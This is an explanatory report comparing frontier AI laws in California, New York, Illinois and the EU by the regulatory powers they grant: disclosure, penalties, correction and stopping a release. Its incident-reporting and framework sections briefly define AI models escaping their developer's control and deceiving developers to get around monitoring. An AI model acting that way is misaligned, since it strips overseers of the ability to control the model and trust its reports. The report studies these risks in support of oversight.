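# What frontier AI laws let regulators do: explanation, penalties, correction and stopping a release (2024 to 2026)

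## The laws covered and what accountability means

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots and software agents. Between 2024 and 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union passed such laws, partly out of worry that these models could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or escape their developers' control. The laws impose similar duties on developers, who must write down how they assess and manage the worst risks, publish at least some of that, and tell a public office when something goes badly wrong.

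The laws differ far more in what a public office can do if the developer's safety work looks inadequate. Suppose a company publishes a safety plan, follows it and describes it truthfully, but an official thinks the plan is too weak. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, the official can probably do very little. The state can sue a company over a missing document, an unreported incident, a misleading statement or a failure to follow its own plan, but not over an honest, weak plan unless it omits one of the ten topics a plan must cover. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can go further. Its powers include requiring measures that reduce the risk and, in serious cases, requesting that the company withdraw the model from the market, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

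### Accountability as a relationship

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which has to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can question the actor and judge its answers. The actor may face consequences. Bovens proposed this narrow definition because people use the word loosely, mostly as praise. In frontier AI law, the actor is a developer and the forum is an oversight body, meaning the public office that receives the explanation or acts on it, such as an attorney general, a state agency or the Commission's AI Office.

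Bovens had public officials in mind, particularly those of the EU, but his definition carries over to companies with little loss, because his actors can be organisations and his forums include courts and audit offices. He traces the word "accountability" to the England of William I, who in 1085 required property holders to give a count of what they possessed. Much later, the word came to mean citizens calling their rulers to account. Frontier AI laws return to the older arrangement, in which the state calls private parties to account.

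Under this definition, a developer that posts its safety plan on a website is being transparent, but posting the plan does not by itself make it accountable, because no particular body has to read the plan or respond to it. Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it need not involve scrutiny by a specific forum.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability also requires sanctions. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes sanctions in the definition, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He then widens "sanction" to "consequences", since an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still be very effective at securing redress. Only the possibility matters, so a law that nobody has yet enforced can still create accountability. The forum doesn't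 have to impose the consequence itself. In Bovens's example, audit offices expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to apply pressure. Similarly, in California an emergency-management office receives the reports, and only the Attorney General can go to court.

The political scientist Andreas Schedler divided accountability into answerability and enforcement in his chapter for the Journal of Democracy book *The Self-Restraining State* (1999). Answerability is the obligation to tell others what one is doing and to explain it. Enforcement is the capacity to impose sanctions on those who have violated their duties. The distinction is useful for frontier AI laws because a legislature can require a lot of answerability while providing little enforcement.

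Prior approval, which bars a developer from releasing a model until an official has judged it acceptable, is strictly a form of control but not of accountability. Bovens holds that accountability is by nature retrospective, with actors accounting to a forum after the fact. Orders and directives that steer conduct in advance belong to the wider category of control, because they do not in themselves involve a procedure in which anyone explains anything. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a scholarly chapter from Cambridge, likewise holds that accountability "basically takes place ex post", even though forums may monitor conduct as it happens.

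Bovens's own text still gives a good reason to class the power to stop a release with the other powers. Among the consequences an actor may face, he counts the forum's use of a veto to block or amend the actor's decisions. He also describes ministers who must defend their position to a parliamentary committee before they leave for Brussels, and who may have to change it if the committee is not convinced. A regulator that reads a developer's risk assessment and refuses the release is in much the same position as that committee. The developer has explained work already done (the training and the tests), an official has judged the explanation, and a consequence follows. A flat ban on models above a certain size would only be control, because nobody would hear an explanation.

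### Four kinds of power

Frontier AI laws give public bodies four kinds of power. A duty to explain requires a developer to publish, file or report information about a model's risks and how the developer manages them. A false-statement penalty is a fine for materially untrue or misleading statements about those risks or about compliance. Corrective power is the authority to make a developer change what it does, through an official's decision or a court order. Power to stop release is the authority to keep a model off the market or to withdraw it after release.

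In Schedler's terms, the duty to explain is answerability, and the powers to penalize, correct and stop a release are enforcement. The enforcement powers respond to different failings. To fine a company for a false statement, the state has to show that the company misdescribed its conduct, whereas to order a correction, an official has to find fault with the conduct itself, even if the company described it candidly. SB 53 therefore gives little help to the official in the earlier example.

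Some laws add a power to check the developer's account through an audit or an evaluation of the model. This supports the other powers, because an official who cannot verify a report will struggle to show that it is false or that the model is dangerous. A single section of a statute may grant several of these powers.

### Whom the laws cover

The three enacted American statutes use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or basic calculations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

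The second threshold, which separates large developers from other frontier developers, affects both duties and penalties. Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, a category of serious events that each law defines, to the state. Only large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. In all three statutes, the main civil penalty applies only to large developers, so a small firm that trained a frontier model would have duties but would not face that penalty.

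The three states also define "catastrophic risk" the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Widespread harm that is scattered across many smaller incidents falls outside the definition.

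### The five regimes

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, asking for regulation better grounded in evidence about how AI capabilities develop. The bill used the same computing threshold as the later statutes but covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, and the Attorney General would have enforced it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers would have needed safety protocols and the means to shut a model down completely before they began training it. These requirements make the bill the natural point of comparison for the later statutes.

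The EU's AI Act has the broadest scope. Its rules bind providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties on evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the provider's revenue. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025 to models that came onto the market from that day, and providers of older models generally have until August 2, 2027. The AI Office supervises providers, but it gained the power to enforce these duties only on August 2, 2026. The EU's later postponement of its rules on high-risk AI systems did not change that date.

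Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's second attempt at a frontier AI law, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It was the first American statute in force specifically about frontier models. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and large developers' summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of their own models. The Attorney General brings any lawsuit. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions to fit the technology, though only the legislature can change them.

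The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Some see that as a merit. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a stronger argument against statutes that spell out technical safeguards than against corrective power, which lets an official respond to a particular model without the legislature having to guess in advance which safeguards will be good.

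New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, exists in two versions. The legislature passed the first in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* made those changes by repealing the whole 2025 text and replacing it with a new article. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Comparisons written before the amendment, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, describe rules that never came into force.

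The amended act creates an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services to receive reports and write regulations, while the Attorney General sues for the main penalties. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement, giving its names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and paid its share of the office's costs. This filing condition resembles a licence, but no official has to review or approve the model on its merits.

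Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (a single agency) oversees the act together with the Attorney General, and both receive incident reports. The act takes effect in two stages. From January 1, 2027, large developers must meet a filing condition much like New York's, and whistleblower protections begin. The provisions on incident reports and on false statements about catastrophic risk have no later start date, so on a plain reading they begin then too. The duty to publish a framework begins on January 1, 2028, as does the requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audit requirement sets Illinois apart, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single it out in *Illinois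 Enacts AI Safety Law*.

Lawyers disagree about how close the three state laws come to a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a national standard in practice, because developers of frontier models will operate in all three states. Wiley's lawyers, writing about New York alone, saw some of its provisions as a marked departure from California's. Both descriptions are fair. The definitions match almost word for word, but a developer would have to report a serious incident to a different office in each state, and California allows 15 days where New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

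All three also depend on federal policy. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers and has pressed for a federal law to replace the differing state laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

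## Six questions for classifying a power

Statutes seldom announce which kind of power a provision grants. Drafters spread the relevant words across sections on duties, penalties and remedies, and the same verb can mean different things in two laws. The answers to six questions usually settle the matter:

1. Who holds the power?
2. Does it apply before a product's release, after it, or both?
3. What sets it off?
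4. What can its holder demand?
5. Who decides: an official, a court, or the company itself?
6. What happens if the company refuses?

Most powers can be classified by what the holder can demand. Each of the four kinds lets the holder demand something different: information, payment after an untrue statement, a change in conduct, or a halt to sales. An order to fix a fault before selling any more units uses both the power to correct and the power to stop release, so it belongs under both headings.

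Legislatures attach fines to almost every duty, so classifying a fine requires looking at the duty it enforces. A fine for failing to file a report enforces the duty to explain. A fine for a misleading report is a false-statement penalty, and a fine for failing to follow a published plan is close to one, because the company's conduct no longer matches what it published. A power's reach also depends on what triggers it. Some officials can act only when a company has broken a rule, while others can act whenever they find the product dangerous.

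Timing separates prior approval from a power to withdraw a product already on sale. For AI models, dates before release also matter. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) considered licences for developing a model as well as for deploying it widely, partly because someone could steal or leak a model before a power that begins at release would apply. The paper was cautious about licensing, however, and suggested that requiring it for the systems of 2023 could burden developers more than the risks justified.

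Who holds a power, who decides, and what happens if a company refuses rarely change the kind of power, but they show how strong it is. An agency that can order a repair on its own authority and an attorney general who can ask a judge for the same order both have corrective power, though the attorney general has to win a lawsuit before the company must do anything.

### Examples from other industries

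Four older bodies of American law, whose basic effect is well known, give the questions a trial run.

Securities disclosure is a duty to explain. Federal law requires every company with registered securities to file the annual and quarterly reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prescribes. The SEC can dictate the reports' layout, the items on the balance sheet and the methods for valuing assets. It can also require independent accountants to certify the annual report, which is a power to check. The reports are due on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects the company of anything, and a company that loses money every quarter complies fully by reporting its losses. If a company refuses to file, a separate section of the law lets the SEC ask a federal court to order it to. The SEC can also subpoena records in an investigation. If a company ignores the subpoena,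 a court can order it to comply, and can punish it for contempt if it disobeys the order.

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud, is an example of a rule against false statements. It prohibits untrue statements of material fact, and omissions of material fact that make other statements misleading, in connection with the purchase or sale of a security (eCFR, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*). If a company truthfully told investors that its only factory was close to collapse, the rule would not let the SEC make it repair the building.

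The rule contains only the prohibition, and the penalties are in the statute. Before inflation adjustments, a court can fine a company up to $50,000 for an ordinary violation, $250,000 for one involving fraud or reckless disregard of a requirement, and $500,000 if the fraud also caused or seriously risked substantial losses to others. If the company gained more than that from the violation, the limit rises to the amount it gained. The SEC could once impose penalties for fraud in its own proceedings. The Supreme Court ended that in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) because the Seventh Amendment gives defendants a right to a jury in such cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The answer to "who decides" therefore changed from an official to a court, but the penalty still punishes the same false statements.

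Vehicle recalls are an example of corrective power. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the Secretary of Transportation first decides, after testing, inspection or investigation, whether a vehicle has a safety defect or fails a safety standard. If the Secretary initially decides that it does, the Secretary must immediately notify the manufacturer, share the information behind the decision and publish a notice. The manufacturer can then argue that there is no defect or that the defect doesn't affect safety, and any other interested person can also comment. Only then may the Secretary make a final decision. If that decision confirms the defect or failure, the Secretary must order the manufacturer to notify owners, purchasers and dealers and to remedy the problem.

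A manufacturer that met every safety standard can still face such an order, because a safety defect is enough. While the manufacturer contests the order in court, the Secretary can require a provisional notice under the U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce*. The notice gives owners the reasons for the decision and the measures the Secretary considers necessary to avoid an unreasonable risk, but the free repair depends on the outcome of the case.

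Drug approval is an example of prior approval, the strongest form of the power to stop a release. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, nobody may introduce a new drug into interstate commerce until an approval is in effect. The company files full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed labelling. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, in practice the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then has 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing. The FDA must refuse approval if the tests show that the drug is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe. The company can appeal to a federal court within 60 days, but the court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and the refusal stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends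 it.

The two statutes lead to opposite results when a product's safety is uncertain. The Secretary of Transportation has no basis for a recall when nobody can tell whether a car has a dangerous defect, but the FDA must refuse a drug when there is too little information to tell whether it is safe. For a new technology whose risks are hard to measure, this difference may matter more than the size of any fine.

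### Why each law gets a profile

Drug law also shows how a single label can leave out parts of a statute. It is a licensing law, but the same section requires companies to explain themselves in detail and makes an untrue statement of a material fact a ground for withdrawing approval, so the consequences can go beyond a fine. It also contains a corrective power, although it doesn't call it that. The FDA can give a company written notice that its manufacturing methods are inadequate, and if the company doesn't fix them within a reasonable time, the FDA can withdraw approval after a hearing. If the Secretary finds an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards, but can't delegate that decision.

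Broad categories cause a similar problem. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME$^{2}$D Model* (2025), a paper that assesses current AI regulation, sorts regulators' tools into registration and disclosure, monitoring, and enforcement. These categories are a reasonable way to describe a regulatory system, but enforcement can include both a small fine for a late report and the removal of a product from the market. Two laws that both provide for enforcement could therefore give officials very different powers.

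A profile instead records, for each of the four kinds of power, whether a public body has it and on what terms. Some entries will be blank. "Transparency law" fairly describes most of SB 53, for example, but a profile would also show that the state can sue a developer that departs from its own published plan, and that no official can reject the plan as too weak.

### Four common mistakes

A company's duty can be mistaken for an official's power. The vehicle statute gives the Secretary the power to order a recall, but it also requires a manufacturer to notify the Secretary and owners of a defect if the manufacturer "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. A manufacturer that honestly concludes the defect is harmless owes no notice under that provision, and the Secretary must use the separate power to overrule it. A rule that a developer must not release a dangerous model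 would likewise leave the decision to the developer unless another provision let somebody enforce the rule.

The reverse error is also possible, because the provision that enforces a duty may be many pages away from it. Securities law, for example, lets a federal court, at the SEC's request, order anyone to comply with any duty in the statute. Anyone classifying a duty should therefore read the remedies section first. Among the frontier AI provisions, SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely is easy to misread.

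Verbs are also a poor guide to classifying a power. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone carriers, issued "forfeiture orders" against four of them over their handling of customers' location data, including one of about $57 million against AT&T. The carriers paid and then challenged the orders in court. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure, by eight votes to one, because the orders were not binding. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a carrier that does nothing has to pay only if the Justice Department sues and wins a trial in which the FCC's findings have no effect. Until then, the debt accrues no interest, and the FCC cannot hold it against the carrier in other proceedings. Justice Clarence Thomas, the lone dissenter, agreed with the majority about the jury right but would have reimbursed the carriers, who in his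 view had paid believing in good faith that they had to. If he was right, even large companies had misjudged whether an "order" was binding.

A power described in mild terms can also have serious consequences. A company that ignores the FDA's written notice about manufacturing methods can lose the right to sell the drug. Similarly, the AI Act lets the European Commission "request" measures from a developer, but that word alone doesn't show what would happen if the developer refused.

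A fine is also different from an order to change. Under U.S. securities law, the SEC can ask a court for an injunction against conduct that breaks the law, and it can separately ask for a civil penalty for what the company has already done. The penalty goes to the Treasury. Constitutional law makes much the same distinction. In *Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court treated civil penalties as punishment, which carries the right to a jury, whereas injunctions come from equity courts, which historically did not use juries.

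A large enough fine can sometimes change conduct as surely as an order does, especially if it recurs. When a company keeps violating an SEC cease-and-desist order, each day counts as a separate offence, so the fines build up until it complies. But those fines enforce an existing order, and a single fixed fine may do very little. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the level at which the American frontier laws begin to treat a developer as large, earns the top fixed securities penalty of $500,000 in about nine hours. A fine for one false statement also doesn't specify what the company must do about the risk it misdescribed. SB 53's penalty for departing from a published plan is easy to mistake for a power to order a change in conduct.

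The last confusion is between a register and a licence. Both can make it illegal to operate without completing some paperwork, but an official can refuse a licence on the merits. Even specialists mix up the terms. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME$^{2}$D Model* describes the FDA's system as "licensing (registration)". Under the U.S. Code, brokers and dealers may not trade a security on a national exchange unless its registration is effective, and the issuer registers it by filing an application with the exchange and a copy with the SEC. The SEC doesn't have to find that the company is a sound investment, whereas the FDA does have to judge the drug.

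Some schemes fall between the two. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files the required information about the drug and the trial. This is a filing condition, because the company doesn't need approval. But the FDA can impose a "clinical hold" that forbids the trial at any time if, for instance, the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants. It must give its reasons in writing and answer a request to lift the hold within 30 days. This power is separate from the filing rule, so classifying the filing conditions in New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also requires checking whether a regulator has a separate power to intervene.

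## Duties to explain: what must be published, filed and reported

All five regimes make developers explain how they manage the risks of their models. A law can list what every developer must disclose and when, or let an official require a particular developer to answer questions. The three American statutes rely almost entirely on lists, while the EU AI Act does both.

A power to request information is useful when a document covers every required topic but explains too little. Suppose a developer's framework describes a test of whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and an official suspects that the test is too easy. If the law only lists the topics a framework must cover, the official can check only that the developer covered this one. An official who can also request information can demand the test itself, the results and the reasons for choosing it.

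### Safety frameworks

SB 53, or to use its formal name the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework
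2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations when those assessments call for them
4. reviewing the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report
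7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model, from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that all this happens
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

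A developer has to describe only how it "approaches" each topic, so nothing in the list sets a threshold or obliges a company to hire outside testers. A developer that said it seldom uses third parties, and explained why, would seem to have covered the fifth topic. The legislature chose this deliberately. One of its findings states an intent "to create more transparency" and adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

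The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that relaxed a risk threshold would therefore have to explain why publicly, though no official could reject the explanation.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the ten topics but requires a framework to describe "in detail how" the developer "handles" each one. A statement of general philosophy about third-party testing might satisfy California's "approaches", but it would be a poor account of how a company handles testing. The phrase "in detail" also lets the state argue that a vague paragraph doesn't comply, though it probably won't help against a framework that describes weak practices in detail. The Illinois statute uses California's "approaches" and omits "in detail", so a company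 that writes a single framework for all three states has to write it to New York's standard.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a more exact document, and required it earlier. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol that stated its requirements "in an objective manner and with sufficient detail and specificity", so that the developer or a third party could readily tell whether the developer had followed it. Six of the required parts would have had to be described "in detail", including the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down and the procedure for changing the protocol.

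The protocol's protections also had to be good enough that, if they worked, the developer would have met its duty to take reasonable care against "critical harm". The bill used that term for events such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage. An honest but weak protocol could therefore have broken the law, unlike a complete but weak framework under SB 53.

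### Reports on new models

All three state laws also require a transparency report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version. A smaller frontier developer's report has seven items, most of them ordinary product information: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

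Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies often publish with a new model. California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough depth, so the statute largely makes an existing practice mandatory.

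The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. A company can post it at the moment it releases the model, which leaves officials and the public no time to read it and object first. Deployment means making the model available to third parties for use, but it excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation, so giving outside testers access to a model for evaluation doesn't trigger the report.

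The statute that the Illinois General Assembly passed adds one requirement of its own, that large developers provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should help researchers compare results across companies. The provision on these reports has no delayed start date, so on a plain reading it applies from January 1, 2027, a year before Illinois requires the frameworks that the summaries are supposed to reflect. In practice, large developers will already have written frameworks for California.

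Developers decide what to redact from the documents they publish. The three statutes allow redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. None of the statutes explicitly gives the state office a right to read that version.

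SB 1047 would have given the California Attorney General access to the unredacted protocol on request. It would also have required a compliance statement, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of a model's first release or its first use for anything other than training and evaluation, and every year after that while the model remained in use. The statement would have had to assess the harms the model could cause, explain how the signing officer had verified compliance, and assess the risk that following the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent those harms. None of the enacted state laws requires a named executive to sign an assessment of whether the company's plan might fail.

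### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a powerful model for its own research and engineering long before it sells access to anyone, and it does not have to publish a transparency report during that period. The state laws instead require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, normally every three months.

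The statutes differ on who controls the reporting schedule. In California, the developer can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the developer can request a different schedule, but the new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to it. Illinois likewise requires the agreement of its emergency-management agency. A developer that wanted to report once a year could try it in California, and the state would have to argue that the schedule was unreasonable. In the other two states, officials could refuse the change and hold the developer to three months.

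The summaries are a weak form of explanation in other respects. The duty covers "any assessment", so it applies only if the company has made one. The frameworks partly reduce that problem, because a company must describe how it assesses internal use and then follow its own description. But no statute specifies what a summary must contain or how long it should be. All three statutes require officials to review developers' incident reports, but none requires them to review these summaries.

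The public can't read the summaries either, because all three statutes exempt them from public-records law. New York's office may pass them on to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The equivalent clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not internal-use summaries. So an expert elsewhere in state government might never see the document that describes the riskiest use of an unreleased model.

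### Incident reports

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
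- a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights but hadn't used them to hurt anyone, the developer would have no duty under these definitions to report the theft.

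SB 1047 defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as any event from a short list that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The list included theft or escape of the model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user". The bill was designed to give warning before a disaster, whereas the enacted definitions mostly apply only after someone has been hurt.

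The deadlines also start at different points. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. Under California's wording, a company that is still investigating can argue that it hasn't yet discovered an incident. A reasonable-belief test makes that argument much harder, so the difference in wording may matter as much as the gap between 72 hours and 15 days.

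If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the office that receives ordinary incident reports.

The report can be short. The reporting form covers the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A company seldom understands a serious failure within three days, so the first report will often contain little detail. A developer that later learns more "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. Officials must review what they receive, but neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act lets them require a second, fuller account. New York's office can't require one for an individual report either, though it could adopt a rule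 requiring developers to supply more information after an incident.

Federal rules could change who receives these reports. California's emergency office can designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that declares it will follow that standard satisfies the state duty. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state might stop receiving them. New York allows the same substitution but requires the developer to send copies to the state's office at the same time. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

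The public will learn of incidents mainly through annual reports of anonymized, aggregated information, which will start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Few companies train models above the threshold, so officials may have to keep these reports vague to avoid identifying anyone.

Employees can give the state information that a developer leaves out. SB 53 and the Illinois act protect staff who work on critical-safety risks if they tell the Attorney General about a violation or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. New York's act has no such protection, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. SB 53 and the Illinois act also require, in almost the same words, an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, although the firm says Illinois goes beyond California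 on this point.

### The EU's documentation and model reports

The EU's basic documentation duty covers far more models than the American laws do. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold. *Article 53*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of such a model to keep up-to-date technical documentation on its training, testing and evaluation results, so that the AI Office can have it "upon request". *Annex XI*, on the same site, sets the minimum contents, which vary with the model's size and risk profile.

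An EU provider must keep technical documentation but need not publish it, and gives it to officials who ask for it. An American developer publishes its framework at once, with its own redactions.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't set a specific number of days for these reports.

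The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, gives the details. A provider can sign it to help show that it complies. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories write a safety and security framework and give the AI Office access to it. They also give the AI Office a model report for each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes how the company assessed and reduced the systemic risks, and justifies its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. An American transparency report only summarizes assessments and results, so a developer can publish one without arguing that the release is safe enough.

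The chapter also turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for first reports. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property. A serious breach counts even if nobody dies, so the EU chapter would cover thefts of model weights that fall outside the American definitions.

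Under Article 55, a provider that doesn't follow an approved code or a harmonised European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A company that refuses to sign the code therefore still has to explain how it complies.

The table gives the main deadlines and recipients.

| | SB 53 (California) | Amended RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | EU AI Act |
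|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan or documentation | Public; changes within 30 days | Public; changes within 30 days | Public from 2028; changes within 30 days | Before training; redacted copy to the public and the Attorney General; changes within 30 days | AI Office, on request |
| New model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release | Attorney General, within 30 days of first use or release, then yearly | AI Office, normally by release (code signatories) |
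| Internal use | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Department of Financial Services, every three months or on an agreed schedule | Emergency-management agency, every three months or on an agreed schedule | Part of the compliance statement | No separate summary |
| Serious incident | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Emergency-management agency and Attorney General, 72 hours | Attorney General, 72 hours | AI Office, "without undue delay"; two to 15 days for code signatories |
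| Imminent risk to life | Appropriate authority, 24 hours | Appropriate authority, 24 hours | Appropriate authority, 24 hours | No separate deadline | No separate deadline |
| Company details | None | Department of Financial Services, every two years | Emergency-management agency, yearly | None | Notice to the Commission of a model with systemic risk |

### Who can ask follow-up questions

Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum that can question the actor as well as receive documents from it. In the EU, *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission question providers. The Commission may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, "or any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies, and the provider "shall supply" it.

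The AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider before formally requesting information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they supply.

The AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can ask the Commission to send questions to a provider when the panel needs the answers for its work. The implementing rules in Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025) also let the panel ask for access to the answers, with due regard for trade secrets. This may prove useful because the people most likely to notice a flaw in a safety test are often outside government.

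Ordinary requests under Article 91 must serve to assess compliance. This limit is loose for the most capable models, because Article 55 obliges their providers to mitigate systemic risks, so whether a safeguard works is itself a question about compliance. A similar clause in SB 53 would give officials much less to ask about. California's main duties are to publish a framework, follow it and report truthfully, so questions about compliance would mostly concern whether the company kept its own promises.

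None of the three state statutes contains a power like Article 91, although several provisions come close. New York and Illinois both require a large developer to name three contact people in its disclosure statement, with a point of contact "responsible for receiving inquiries" from the state, but neither requires the developer to answer those inquiries. Both also require the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by" the office or agency. Read alone, those words could cover almost anything, but they appear in a section about names, addresses and owners, so a court would probably hesitate to let the state use them to demand safety information.

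Illinois lets its agency and Attorney General see a developer's independent audit report on request. This right adds very little, because the developer can redact the version they see and must already send both offices a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

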